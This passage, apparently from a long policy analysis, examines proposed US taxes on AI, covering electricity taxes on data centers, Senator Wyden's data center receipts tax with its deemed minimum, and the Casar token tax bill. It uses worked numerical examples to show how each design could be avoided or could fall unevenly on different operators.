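These totals include some small data centers that the bill would exempt. Even so, $1.76 billion is probably too low for any year in which the tax could take effect. Between $2 billion and $3 billion seems more realistic for 2026, and revenue would rise after that if the industry kept growing. Virginia's budget also suggests that the projection is out of date, because its $600 million estimate is based on 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours in that state alone, which would be nearly a third of the 2023 national total.

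The revenue would go in equal shares to five federal funds. If the tax raised $1.76 billion a year, each would receive $352 million. The funds are the Land and Water Conservation Fund, which pays for parks and public land; the Housing Trust Fund, for affordable homes; the Superfund, for cleaning up hazardous waste; the Highway Trust Fund; and a new Energy Technology Trust Fund. The last would cover the cost of federal loan guarantees for energy projects, so part of the tax might eventually help build power plants. No share is set aside for people who lose work to AI or for households whose electricity bills go up because of data centers.

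### Graduated rates, surcharges and sales taxes

Warren's proposal is less specific and includes no rate. In a May 27 article for TIME, which her office published as *Warren for TIME* (Warren, 2026), she called for "a reasonable excise tax on the energy used by data centers" and added that "the bigger the data center, the more they pay." The money would help pay for programs including universal health care, free education, a jobs guarantee and better unemployment insurance. The advocacy group Public Citizen has asked Senator Ron Wyden to add an energy tax to his own plan.

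A flat rate already makes bigger data centers pay more, since a 100 megawatt site owes ten times as much as a 10 megawatt site. Warren may have meant only this, or she may have meant a rate that rises with size. Suppose the rate were 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on the first 50 megawatts of a site's load and 2 cents on the rest. A 100 megawatt site at full load would owe $13.1 million a year, while two separate 50 megawatt sites would owe $8.8 million in total. A graduated tax therefore rewards companies for splitting their sites, unless it combines the load of all the sites a company owns.

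Broadband Breakfast's *Elizabeth Warren* (2026) describes the proposal as a tax "on a per-kilowatt basis," which would be yet another kind of tax. Kilowatts measure how much power a site can draw at one moment, while kilowatt-hours measure the electricity it has used over time. An operator would owe a tax on capacity even when its servers were idle, much as it would with a tax on the value of its equipment.

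California's S.B. 1168 has a narrower purpose. As introduced in February 2026, it would make large data centers pay surcharges to cover the cost of their extra energy demand, according to Bloomberg Tax's *California to Consider Taxing Data Centers for Energy Rate Hikes* (2026). Because the surcharge would depend on the cost to the electricity system, two data centers doing the same amount of computing could owe quite different sums if one was in a place with spare capacity on its power lines.

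North Carolina ended an exemption, and since late August 2026 the affected data centers have paid the ordinary 7% state and local sales tax on their electricity, according to Grant Thornton's *North Carolina and Virginia address taxation of data centers*. They must also report quarterly on the tax they pay, according to the North Carolina Department of Revenue's *Important Notice*. Sweden and Norway have also ended reduced electricity tax rates for data centers, and Finland was moving them to its general rate in July.

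North Carolina's is a percentage tax, while Virginia's and Salinas's are per-unit taxes. The table below assumes 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Tax | Rate | Hypothetical server, per year | 100 megawatt site at full load, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina | 7% of the price | $700 | $6.1 million |
| H.R. 10102 | 1 cent | $1,000 | $8.8 million |
| Virginia | 1.1 cents | $1,100 | $9.6 million |

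North Carolina's tax would exceed Virginia's if electricity cost more than 15.7 cents per kilowatt-hour. North Carolina's is a sales tax, so an operator that runs its own generator may owe tax on the fuel but owes none on the electricity it generates, a gap that Virginia closed.

### What 1 cent means to an AI company

Under H.R. 10102, the 100 megawatt site uses 100,000 kilowatts for 8,760 hours a year, or 876 million kilowatt-hours, and owes $8.76 million. The site has enough power for 8,760 of the hypothetical servers, which cost $3.5 billion to buy and bring in $1.75 billion a year in rent. The tax equals 0.5% of that rent. It would take more than ten years for the tax to cost the owner as much as losing bonus depreciation under Warner's bill.

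The share is about the same for a single chip. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips draws up to 14.3 kilowatts, or 1.8 kilowatts per chip, and cooling brings this to roughly 2 kilowatts. The tax is therefore 2 cents for each hour the chip runs. Rents depend on the contract and on how scarce the chips are. The tax is 0.8% of the rent at $2.50 an hour, 0.5% at $4 and 0.25% at $8.

The same cent is a much larger share of the price of electricity, adding 10% if power costs 10 cents. But it barely raises the price of the finished service, because electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing compared with the chips.

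The Salinas tax would take a larger share of revenue from some other data center users than from the AI site. A bitcoin mine that pays 5 cents per kilowatt-hour and spends 60% of its revenue on electricity would owe 12% of its revenue, 24 times the AI site's share. The tax would also take a larger share of the revenue from old AI chips than from new ones. If a server's rent has dropped from $200,000 to $40,000 a year and it uses as much power as before, the tax rises from 0.5% of the rent to 2.5%. So a tax that its supporters present as a tax on AI might close some bitcoin mines and retire some old servers before it had much effect on the newest AI systems.

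### What the meter misses

An electricity meter does not record what the electricity was for, so a kilowatt-hour used to train a language model is taxed the same as one used to store hospital records or stream a film. Taxing every large data center, as Virginia does and Salinas would, avoids the measurement problem in Warner's 20% condition but makes many companies with little connection to AI pay. A separate meter for each row of servers would help only if the tax office also knew which programs ran on them, and the same chip can switch from one kind of work to another within minutes.

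The meter at the property line also records the power used for cooling and lighting and the power lost in electrical equipment. If the servers in two buildings do identical work, but one building needs an extra 10% of power for overhead and the other an extra 50%, the tax on the second is 36% higher. That difference is reasonable if the aim is to save energy, but it is a measurement error if the aim is to tax computing. Operators in hot climates would probably pay more for the same work.

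A utility's meter also doesn't record power that a data center generates for itself. Virginia covers this power through the separate return for self-supplied electricity. H.R. 10102 taxes all the electricity a data center uses, which should include power it generates, but the bill has no rule for reporting that power. The annual disclosures in Warner's bill would fill part of this gap. Neither tax would cover AI that runs outside data centers, on a phone, a laptop or a few servers in an office.

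People also disagree about whether electricity use is a good stand-in for harm. TaxProf Blog describes Virginia's tax as Pigouvian, meaning that it makes people pay for damage they do to others, and calls electricity a reasonable proxy for the local harms of data centers. Donnellan sees the tax mainly as a way to raise revenue. The rate doesn't vary with how clean the power is, how crowded the power lines are, or whether demand is at its peak. The money goes to the general fund rather than to new power lines or lower bills. I think Donnellan has the better case because of the refund. A state that wanted to charge for damage would have no reason to stop charging at 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours.

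### Why efficient chips gain more than AI use loses

An operator can reduce its electricity tax by doing less computing or by using less electricity for the same computing, but doing less computing also reduces its sales. The hypothetical server processes 100 billion tokens a year, which sell for $300,000, and owes $1,000 under the Salinas bill. Processing 1% fewer tokens saves $10 in tax and about $100 in electricity but loses $3,000 in sales. Using 1% less electricity per token saves the same $110 without reducing sales.

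The effect on prices leads to the same conclusion. The server processes a million tokens with each kilowatt-hour, so the tax adds 1 cent to the cost of a million tokens that sell for $3. If the developer passes all of it on, the price rises by a third of 1%. Even if a 1% price increase made customers use 2% fewer tokens, use would fall by only 0.7%. The same tax makes electricity 10% more expensive for operators. If they responded by using just 0.7% less electricity per token, efficiency would reduce power use as much as lower demand would.

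The tax also tracks AI use less closely as chips become more efficient. If a new server processes three million tokens per kilowatt-hour, the tax per million tokens drops to a third of a cent. A country could then process three times as many tokens without paying more tax, whereas the amount owed under a tax on tokens would triple.

This reward for efficiency is also small. A chip that did the same work with half the power would save the owner of the hypothetical server $5,000 a year in electricity and another $500 in tax, which is not much compared with a purchase price of $400,000. Where power is scarce, operators already have a far stronger reason to save it. In this example, each kilowatt-hour powers computing that rents for $2. An operator that cannot get a bigger grid connection therefore loses $2 for every kilowatt-hour it wastes, and the tax raises that loss to $2.01.

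A higher rate would discourage AI use more, but adding even 10% to the cost of renting a server would take a tax of 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, which would triple the price of power. Bitcoin mines and ordinary web hosts would struggle at much lower rates, and AI companies would have good reason to train their models in another country.

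## Taxing data center receipts: the Wyden proposal

On August 6, 2026, Senator Ron Wyden proposed a tax on data center receipts in the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*, and he released a draft bill on October 23. A tax on receipts depends on the rent a server earns, while a tax on electricity costs the owner of an old server as much as the owner of a new one that rents for five times the price.

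Wyden's proposed Data Center Public Investment excise tax would apply to operators' gross receipts from data centers in the United States, at a "low single-digit" rate. If the hypothetical server rents for $200,000 a year, its operator would owe $2,000 a year for each percentage point of the tax, twice what it would owe under the Salinas electricity tax.

Wyden's staff argue that data centers raise energy prices, use up scarce water and land, and run technology that may put many people out of work, so the companies behind them should help pay for the damage. They expect the hyperscalers to spend about $700 billion on data centers in 2026, and conclude that the industry doesn't need help from the tax code. The plan would therefore end several tax breaks for new data centers, including bonus depreciation and the capital gains break for investors who put money into low-income areas through opportunity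 zone funds.

The plan would also change the rules for real estate investment trusts (REITs), which own buildings and generally pay no corporate income tax on the profit they pass on to shareholders. Rent from new data centers would no longer get this treatment. Roundtable Weekly, the newsletter of a real estate lobby, objects that this would effectively stop investors from using REITs to invest in new data centers. For some landlords, the change could cost more than the receipts tax. Suppose a trust collects $100 million in rent and makes a $30 million profit. At the 21% corporate rate, it would owe $6.3 million on that profit, compared with $2 million under a 2% receipts tax.

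### Which data centers would pay

The staff borrow their definition of a data center from a federal energy law. Like the Salinas bill, the definition covers facilities that mainly contain equipment for handling digital information, whether or not they are used for AI. A data center can be a separate building or part of a larger one with its own cooling and similar equipment.

The staff would exempt internet infrastructure, small corporate IT departments and small local operators. An IT department qualifies only if the business owns it directly, uses it to serve its own workforce and does not sell AI, cloud computing or similar services. Read literally, this could exclude the servers behind a shop's website from the exemption, because they serve customers rather than employees.

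A small local operator would lose its exemption by selling to a hyperscaler. Suppose Microsoft offers a $100,000 contract to an operator with $10 million in yearly receipts. If accepting made all the operator's receipts taxable at 2%, the tax would be about $200,000, twice the value of the contract, so the operator would do better to decline. The staff could avoid this by taxing only the receipts from the hyperscaler.

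Public Citizen (2026) supports the tax but worries that hyperscalers could use the exemption for small operators to avoid it. In comments to the committee, the group suggests that small data centers register with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). It also wants the definition to treat any data center of 20 megawatts or more as relevant. A 20 megawatt site could power about 1,750 of the hypothetical servers, which together rent for $350 million a year. At a 2% rate, an operator just below the threshold would save about $7 million a year, which would give operators a reason to build slightly smaller sites.

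### Who counts as the operator

The tax would fall on the company that runs and maintains the data center and can sell its services. That company is often the legal owner. If the owner leaves these jobs to another company, the other company would pay.

The rule is less clear when a landlord provides the building, power and cooling, and a tenant installs its own servers. Either could count as the operator, because the landlord maintains the building but the tenant sells most of the services. Suppose the tenant pays the landlord $40 million a year and sells computing for $200 million. At 2%, the tax is $800,000 if the landlord is the operator and $4 million if the tenant is. If both have to pay, the total is $4.8 million, because the government taxes the landlord's $40 million twice, the second time as part of the tenant's price. A company that owned both the building and the servers would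 owe $4 million for the same computing.

Public Citizen wants the committee to consider taxing private equity firms and outside vendors that own or help run data centers. This might stop a technology company from avoiding the tax by having an investor own its data center. But if the investor and the operator both paid tax on their full receipts, they would have the same double taxation problem as the landlord and tenant.

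### The reduction for older equipment

The staff date the current building boom from the end of 2023, so they would reduce the tax on data centers with older assets. In their example, a data center has $1 million of assets that went into service in 2023 and $4 million from 2025. The older assets are 20% of the total, so the tax falls by 20%. The calculation uses original cost, before depreciation, so older assets count in full until the operator removes them. The largest companies would not get the reduction.

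Public Citizen warns that a company might expand an old site to avoid the tax. The formula limits this because every new server lowers the exempt share, but it doesn't prevent it entirely because old equipment usually earns less than new equipment that cost the same. Suppose a site has $100 million of old assets that bring in $10 million a year and $400 million of new ones that bring in $200 million. Old assets make up 20% of the total, so the formula exempts 20% of the $210 million in receipts, or $42 million, even though the old assets earned only $10 million. At a 2% rate, the operator saves $840,000, including $640,000 in tax on what the new equipment earned.

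Companies might save more under the other half of the plan by expanding an old site. The staff would deny bonus depreciation for assets used "to build and supply a new data center." A company that added $1 billion of servers to an existing site could argue that the rule doesn't apply, and so keep a deduction worth about $26 million.

### When a company is its own customer

A simple receipts tax would raise no money when a company such as Google runs AI models on its own servers, but a developer that rented the same servers would probably pay some of the tax through a higher price.

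Other arrangements produce receipts that are too low or hard to measure. An operator might sell computing cheaply to a company it partly owns, or use some of its servers itself and rent the rest to a competitor. A hyperscaler might promise to lease an entire data center for many years before it is built, which gives the hyperscaler much of an owner's control while another company holds the title.

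The staff's answer is to estimate what the data center should have taken in. They would add together part of the cost of the building and equipment, the year's expenses (such as rent, wages and electricity) and a profit markup based on returns in the technology industry. The total is the data center's deemed minimum gross receipts. The operator would then pay tax on this minimum or on its actual receipts, whichever is larger:

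Tax = rate × the larger of actual receipts and [costs × (1 + markup)]

Tax authorities already use a similar "cost-plus" method to check the prices that companies charge their own subsidiaries. Its advantage is that a company has records of its costs even when it has no sales.

The minimum would apply only to data centers with ties to very large companies. The staff suggest two thresholds as examples:

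- **Large operators.** If a company has data center assets that originally cost more than $25 billion, the minimum applies to every data center it owns, leases or operates.
- **Large customers.** If a company spends at least $2 billion a year on data center services, the minimum applies to any data center where it uses more than half the services.

The rules would also cover a data center that one of these companies effectively controls through loans, guarantees or other financial arrangements. Buying 62,500 of the hypothetical servers would cost $25 billion, and renting 10,000 of them would cost $2 billion a year. The data centers a developer rents could therefore fall under the rules even if it owns none.

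### A worked example

Suppose a large operator builds a data center with 10,000 of the hypothetical servers and uses all of them for its own chatbot. The servers cost $4 billion, and the operator spreads that cost over four years. All the figures in the table are invented, including the 10% markup and the 2% tax rate.

| Item | Amount for one year ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Share of the servers' cost | 1,000 |
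| Share of the building's cost | 100 |
| Electricity | 100 |
| Wages and maintenance | 300 |
| Total costs | 1,500 |
| Markup of 10% | 150 |
| Deemed minimum gross receipts | 1,650 |
| Tax at 2% | 33 |

Without the minimum, the company would owe nothing. If it rented out all the servers at the market price of $200,000 each, it would take in $2 billion and owe $40 million. The minimum removes most of the tax advantage of using its own data center, but still leaves the company owing $7 million less than if it rented out the servers. A markup of 33% would close that gap.

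The result also depends on accounting rules that the staff have not yet described.

| Change to the example | Deemed minimum ($ million) | Tax at 2% ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,650 | 33.0 |
| Servers' cost spread over six years | 1,283 | 25.7 |
| $300 million of interest counts as a cost | 1,980 | 39.6 |
| Markup of 25% | 1,875 | 37.5 |

A company that pays on the minimum is in effect taxed on its costs. At a 10% markup and a 2% rate, each extra dollar of cost, including the wages of the people who maintain the servers, adds 2.2 cents of tax. On the $4 billion of servers, this comes to $88 million over four years, or 2.2% of their price. The owner of a new data center would also lose bonus depreciation, which costs about 2.6% of the price.

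A company that rents out most of its servers may owe no extra tax for using the rest itself, because the proposal compares its actual receipts with a single minimum for the whole data center. Suppose the company in the example rents out 8,250 servers for $1.65 billion and keeps 1,750 for its chatbot. Its receipts equal the minimum, so it owes the same $33 million, which it would owe on the rented servers alone. A bill could close this gap by calculating a separate minimum for the servers the company uses itself and adding it to the rental receipts.

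A data center's receipts may also be above the minimum in one year and below it in another. Suppose a large operator rents out the same data center but fills only part of it in the first year, taking in $1.2 billion. It pays tax on the $1.65 billion minimum, which costs it an extra $9 million. In the second year it takes in $2.1 billion and pays tax on that amount. Over the two years it owes $75 million, although 2% of its actual receipts is $66 million. The staff may allow a limited tax credit in such cases, but they have not proposed an amount.

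### Data centers abroad and in orbit

The tax would apply to data centers in the United States. The staff say only that the treatment of foreign data centers serving American customers needs more thought, and that other obstacles may already keep companies from moving abroad. The Tax Foundation criticizes the lack of a rule for foreign data centers, which it says could push investment abroad.

The staff are more definite about data centers in space, which companies have proposed but which make up little if any of the industry today. The tax would apply to any services they provide to American customers. If the owner claimed that its satellites were foreign, the customers would have to withhold tax from their payments. At a 2% withholding rate, for example, a company that owed $10 million for computing in orbit would send $200,000 to the government and the rest to the owner. Public Citizen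 would also require American owners and operators to register their data centers in space, so that they couldn't hide sales to American customers.

Under the August plan, an American company could pay tax on computing it rents from orbit but not on computing it rents from Toronto, although withholding would work just as well on payments to a Canadian data center. Withholding would not work on a company that runs its own AI models in orbit, because there is no payment to withhold from. To tax that company, the government would need the deemed minimum and reliable figures on what the satellites cost to build and launch.

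### The October draft and the use of the money

The Senate Finance Committee's October announcement describes the same combination of an excise tax on operators and fewer tax breaks for data centers. It gives neither a tax rate nor thresholds for the deemed minimum. Data centers would also lose research and development tax credits, which were not on the August list. Public Citizen had named these credits in its comments as an example of other benefits to look at.

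In August the staff asked for suggestions on how to use the money. Wyden called the plan a "first step" that would protect taxpayers' money and provide for displaced workers, according to NOTUS's *Democrats’ Split on AI Grows as a New Plan Emerges*. By October he was presenting the excise tax as a way to fund assistance for workers.

On the same day, Wyden released a companion bill, the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, with Democrats Chuck Schumer, Michael Bennet and Elizabeth Warren as co-sponsors. It would set minimum standards for unemployment benefits, extend the benefits during downturns and cover more kinds of workers. Gig workers and others who were still not covered could get a jobseeker's allowance. A new program called Transition Wages would support people who lose their jobs to AI while they train for better-paid work.

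A receipts tax is an awkward way to pay for unemployment benefits because, if a recession reduced demand for computing, it would raise less money just as more people needed help. The deemed minimum would reduce the drop, because the cost of a data center falls more slowly than the rent its owner can charge.

Public Citizen would spend the money more widely, on communities near data centers, apprenticeships, and AI safety and literacy programs, as well as on people who lose their jobs. Some of the money from its suggested energy tax could lower utility bills for low- and moderate-income households. The tax rate could change from year to year if an operator reduced residential energy rates by at least 1%. This condition would be hard to apply because utilities and their regulators set those rates, and it would be difficult to show how much one data center had contributed to a reduction.

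### Could the tax exceed an operator's profit?

Michel (2026), in *Senator Wyden’s AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100 Percent*, argues that the tax could take more than a data center earns. Michel, of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published his calculation in September, before the draft bill came out. He starts with a model by Jared Walczak of the Tax Foundation, in which a stand-alone data center costs $1 billion to build and takes in $220 million a year. Its profit before tax is 15% of revenue, or $33 million.

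Walczak estimated the federal, state and local taxes that an established data center of this kind would owe in 12 places. These taxes, mostly on property, equipment and electricity, range from 24% of profit in Charlotte, North Carolina, to 80% in Santa Clara County, California. Michel adds a 3% receipts tax, which would cost $6.6 million in each place, or 20% of profit. This raises the total to 44% in Charlotte and 100% in Santa Clara County.

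A receipts tax takes a share of profit equal to the tax rate divided by the profit margin, so halving the margin doubles that share. The table keeps revenue at $220 million and leaves out all other taxes.

| Profit margin | Profit ($ million) | Cost of a 1% tax, as a share of profit | Cost of a 3% tax, as a share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11 | 20% | 60% |
| 10% | 22 | 10% | 30% |
| 15% | 33 | 6.7% | 20% |
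| 25% | 55 | 4% | 12% |
| 40% | 88 | 2.5% | 7.5% |

The Tax Foundation makes the same point with a 4% tax, which equals 40% of a company's net income at a 10% margin and 200% at a 2% margin. Property taxes also take a larger share of profit when profit falls, since the building is still worth as much. Michel finds that at a 10% margin, total taxes would exceed 100% of profit in four of the 12 places and 90% in eight.

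The arithmetic is right, but the assumptions push the result up. "Low single-digit" could also mean 1%, which would bring the total in Santa Clara County to about 87% instead of 100%. Michel also adds the full $6.6 million to the operator's tax bill, although businesses can normally deduct an excise tax from their taxable income. At the 21% federal rate, the deduction would save the operator about $1.4 million and lower the total from 100% to about 96%. The operator might also raise its prices, and if customers paid half of the tax, the total would be about 90% even without the deduction. Any assets from before 2024 would reduce the tax further.

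Santa Clara County is also the most extreme of the 12 places. An operator there would already lose 80% of its profit to taxes, most of them local, which is a reason to build elsewhere whether or not the Wyden proposal becomes law.

Some operators, though, could fare worse than Michel calculates, because he leaves out the deemed minimum. Suppose a large operator rents out the data center from the worked example, and a glut of computing pushes the rent down from $200,000 per server to $150,000. It takes in $1.5 billion and has costs of $1.8 billion, including interest, so it loses $300 million. The deemed minimum is still $1.65 billion, so the operator owes 2% of that, or $33 million, which is $3 million more than 2% of its actual receipts.

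Michel also disputes the staff's claim that the tax would fall mainly on the hyperscalers. He argues that if the largest companies are the most profitable, the burden is heavier on smaller operators with thin margins. The staff is measuring total tax paid, while Michel is measuring tax as a share of profit. For example, at a 2% rate, a hyperscaler with $50 billion in receipts and a 40% margin would pay $1 billion, or 5% of its profit. An independent operator with $220 million in receipts and a 10% margin would pay $4.4 million, or 20% of its profit. The exemption for small local operators would help the independent operator only if "small" covered a company of its size and it had no hyperscaler customers.

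### Why tax receipts at all?

Like the Tax Foundation, Michel would rather rely on existing taxes on profits and capital gains. A receipts tax applies before anyone knows whether an investment will succeed. Michel warns that it could end data center construction in the United States, which seems unlikely at a rate of 3% or less. Even if the hypothetical server's operator passed the whole tax on to a developer, the rent would rise from $200,000 to about $206,000, compared with the developer's $300,000 in sales.

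Supporters doubt that the income tax will collect much. Ramzanali notes that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia are among the six public companies with the largest federal tax breaks, and that these breaks saved the five $75 billion in 2025. Meta paid an effective federal rate of 3.6%. A company can't use depreciation or research credits to reduce a tax on receipts.

This is an argument for the whole Wyden plan more than for the receipts tax. If profitable companies pay too little because of bonus depreciation and research credits, ending those breaks addresses the problem directly without hurting unprofitable operators. The receipts tax makes unprofitable operators pay, and they are the ones Michel worries about.

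The staff's better argument for taxing an unprofitable operator is that a data center burdens its neighbors whether or not it makes money. A site that loses $300 million a year uses as much land and water as one that earns $300 million. But receipts are a poor measure of that burden. If rents fell by a quarter, receipts would too, but the servers would use just as much power. The energy tax that Public Citizen wants to add would follow the strain on the grid more closely.

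## Taxing tokens: the AI Tax and Work Protection Act

A tax can also fall on the developer, which turns the data center's computing time into tokens and sells them. The main bill that would tax these sales is H.R. 10044, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which Representatives Greg Casar and Sara Jacobs introduced on August 6 with Valerie Foushee of North Carolina. It would tax AI companies on the value of the tokens their models process or on their AI revenue, whichever produces the larger amount. The rates would rise with unemployment, and the money would pay for public jobs.

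Bill Gates called for a token tax later that month and argued that the tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines," according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Executives at the investment firm Bridgewater Associates made a similar proposal. The labor blog OnLabor calls the price of a token the "wage paid for machine labor."

### How developers count and price tokens

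Before a language model reads text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word may be several. The model then writes its answer one token at a time. Developers count the tokens the model reads and writes, and usually charge more for those it writes. At $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, a request to summarize a 2,000-token contract in 400 tokens costs 0.4 cents.

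Each developer can design its own tokenizer, so a token is not a standard unit like a kilowatt-hour. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue for token taxes but acknowledge that the count depends on the tokenizer and the language. One tokenizer might split a report into 10,000 tokens and another into 13,000. Under a fixed tax per token, the second tokenizer's developer would owe 30% more for processing the same text. A customer writing in a language that the tokenizer splits into smaller pieces would also pay more to ask the same question.

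Tokens are even harder to count because many models reason through a problem in text that the user never sees. A 300-token answer might follow 5,000 tokens of hidden reasoning, and including them would make the taxable count nearly 18 times as high. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, head of the American Action Forum, a conservative think tank, asked "How do you actually identify one token" in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026).

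### Why a fixed sum per token would be unstable

Some proposals would charge a fixed sum per token anyway. The investor Mark Cuban has suggested less than 50 cents per million tokens, according to ranbeer's *Taxing the Machine*, which puts the market at about 1.5 quadrillion tokens a month in late 2025. At the full 50 cents, that volume would raise $9 billion a year. Tom Steyer, while running for governor of California, proposed a fraction of a cent per token, according to Barrientos's *California Billionaire Wants to Tax AI by the Token*. The fraction would have to be very small, because even a hundredth of a cent per token is $100 per million tokens, and the developer in the earlier server example sells a million tokens for $3.

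Falling prices can quickly turn a moderate fixed tax into a prohibitive one. The table compares Cuban's upper limit with a 2% tax on value.

| Price of a million tokens | 50-cent tax, as a share of the price | 2% tax, in cents |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | 17% | 6 |
| $0.30 | 167% | 0.6 |
| $0.03 | 1,667% | 0.06 |

The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, estimates that token prices have recently fallen roughly 200-fold a year. Customers probably save less than that, since many keep moving to newer and more expensive models, but a tenfold fall is enough to move the fixed tax from the first row to the second. If Congress kept lowering the fixed amount to match prices, it would in effect have a percentage tax that always lagged slightly behind them.

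H.R. 10044 avoids most of this by taxing value. As Leddy notes, it defines tokens as discrete units of data, which is broad enough to cover images and sound. The size of each unit also matters less. If a developer redesigned its tokenizer so that each token held twice as much text, it might sell 50 billion tokens at $6 per million instead of 100 billion at $3, and the total would be $300,000 either way.

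### Which companies would pay

The tax would apply to companies that develop, modify or sell access to a qualifying foundation model, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*. Foundation models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, are large models that can do many different tasks. The bill excludes some research and nonprofit uses. The tax would apply to transactions starting one year after the bill became law. The Treasury would write the detailed rules with the Commerce and Labor Departments, and could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency.

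Because developers and sellers are both on the list, the same tokens could be taxed twice. For example, a developer might sell access to its model for $100 to a software company, which resells it for $150. If both owed 3% of their sales and neither received a credit, they would owe $7.50 in total, or 5% of the final price. A developer that sold directly to the same customer for $150 would owe $4.50. The Treasury's rules would have to prevent this double taxation, or the tax would favor companies that both develop models and sell them to customers.

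### The larger of two taxes

When unemployment is low, a company would work out two amounts each year and pay the larger:

Token amount = 2% × market value of the tokens processed

Transaction amount = 3% × (sales of AI services + covered transactions with affiliates)

Affiliates are companies under common ownership or control. Counting these transactions makes it harder for a developer to avoid the tax by selling through an affiliate.

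A developer might process tokens worth $18 billion in a year but have only $10 billion in sales, including those to affiliates, because it gives away the other $8 billion worth through a free chatbot or uses them itself. Its token amount would be $360 million and its transaction amount $300 million, so it would owe the larger amount, $360 million.

The token amount (2% of the tokens' value) is larger than the sales amount (3% of sales) only when the tokens are worth more than 1.5 times sales. For a developer with $10 billion in sales, that means more than $15 billion of tokens. If a company sells all its tokens at the market price, their value equals its sales, so the "token tax" is a 3% tax on its revenue. The hypothetical server's developer, with $300,000 in sales, would owe $9,000 a year, compared with $1,000 under the Salinas electricity tax.

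Under this rule, the developer with $10 billion in sales could therefore give away or use internally another $5 billion worth of tokens without owing more tax. Only the last $3 billion of its free and internal use raises its tax, by $60 million.

Subscriptions can also make a company's token amount exceed its transaction amount. A customer who pays $20 a month and uses $30 worth of tokens generates 60 cents of tax under either measure. If the same customer uses $60 worth, the token amount rises to $1.20 while the transaction amount stays at 60 cents. The actual tax would depend on the company's total across all customers, so light users would offset heavy ones.

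Casar explained the two measures differently in an interview with the New York Times newsletter DealBook, which MATR republished as *The bill to tax A.I. tokens* (2026). He said that taxing whichever measure was higher would stop companies from gaming the system by redefining a token. That would be a good reason to add a second measure to a tax of a fixed sum per token, but redefinition is less of a concern when the tax depends on value. The second measure does prevent a company from reducing its tax by claiming that the tokens it sells are worth less than customers pay for them.

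### Why Casar dropped computing power

In May, Casar (2026) suggested in *Tax AI to Create Jobs* that the tax be based on both tokens and the computing power used to train and run models, with a higher rate for AI used by big corporations than for individual use. As PolicyRisk describes it, the August bill uses revenue instead of computing power and applies the same two rates to all customers.

The change makes the tax easier to calculate, since a company already knows its sales, and mostly exempts training. Gordon and Patel object to taxing training because it discourages the work that improves models, and because the revenue falls as training becomes more efficient. H.R. 10044 could still tax training if "tokens processed" included training text, but the amount would be small. At $3 per million tokens, 20 trillion tokens of training text would be valued at $60 million, and the 2% tax would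 be $1.2 million.

Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing computing power because a tax on calculations, like one on electricity, falls as models become more efficient, even though the output may replace just as much human work. They argue that a token tax would stay the same. That is true of a fixed sum per token, but the percentage tax they propose would also fall if the developer passed its savings on to customers.

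### Valuing free and internal use

The sponsors' summary, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, refers to the value of the tokens that companies "sell," whereas PolicyRisk's summary refers to the tokens they process. A measure based only on tokens sold would exclude free chatbots and internal use, so it would rarely exceed the 1.5 threshold. The rest of this discussion assumes that the bill covers all tokens processed.

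Developers often sell access to the same models they offer for free, so the tax authorities could value free tokens at the paid price. They would have to decide which price to use, because large customers negotiate discounts and developers often charge less for work that can wait a few hours. Free users might also use far fewer tokens if each request cost money.

The developer in the example has unsold tokens worth $8 billion at list price. If it persuaded the Treasury to accept half that price, the total would drop from $18 billion to $14 billion, below the $15 billion threshold, and the company would owe $300 million on its sales. The dispute could save it at most $60 million. A company that put AI summaries on a free search page and sold no AI services would have much more at stake. The token amount would be its whole tax, so halving the valuation would halve what it owed.

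Internal use of an unreleased model is harder to value because nobody outside the company has bought access to the model. The Treasury could compare the model with the company's best public one, or estimate a price from costs, as Wyden would do for data centers whose owners use their own servers. It might not need to value most internal use, however, because an AI developer could describe that use as research and claim the research exclusion. If the Treasury accepted that, the tax would miss much of the AI that developers use to do their own employees' work.

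Measuring revenue can be difficult too. When a company adds an AI assistant to an office software package and raises the price from $20 to $25, its AI revenue might be the extra $5 or a share of the whole $25. At 3%, the tax is 15 cents in the first case and up to 75 cents in the second. The token amount limits how far the company can understate the AI share, but only if customers use the assistant enough.

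### The rule for open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, so there may be no developer selling tokens. Casar's office says the company deploying such a model would pay the tax, but only if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. An insurer that runs one and lays off half its claims department would owe the tax, while a hospital that uses one to translate leaflets it had never translated before would not.

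Most cases lie between those two. Suppose an insurer with 100 claims handlers installs an open-weight model and processes 30% more claims with the same staff. Its payroll has not fallen, but without the model it might have hired 30 more people. Another insurer lets ten employees retire without replacing them, while a third cuts overtime. All three spend less on labor than they otherwise would have, but proving it means estimating how many people each would have employed without AI. An insurer might also cut staff in the same month it installs a model, but because it lost customers.

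Employers also control most of the evidence. Jacobs has co-sponsored a separate bill that would make large employers report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, according to Osmonbekov. Those reports could help the tax authorities find cases, but employers would have a reason to blame layoffs on something else if they were taxed for admitting that AI replaced workers.

The tax might raise too little to justify investigating each employer's staffing. An open-weight model's tokens are fairly easy to value because several cloud companies often sell access to the same model. If an insurer processes two trillion tokens a year at 50 cents per million, the tokens are worth $1 million and a 2% tax raises $20,000. Investigating why ten people left could easily cost more than that. A charge on every large company that runs an open-weight model would be cheaper to collect, but it would also tax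 companies that had kept or added staff.

The current rule treats closed and open-weight models unequally. A business that buys tokens from a closed-model developer may pay part of the tax through higher prices, even if it is hiring. If it switches to an open-weight model on its own servers, it owes nothing as long as it doesn't reduce labor costs. This may be good for workers, but it also gives businesses a reason to move their AI use where the government can't easily measure it.

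### A rate that follows unemployment

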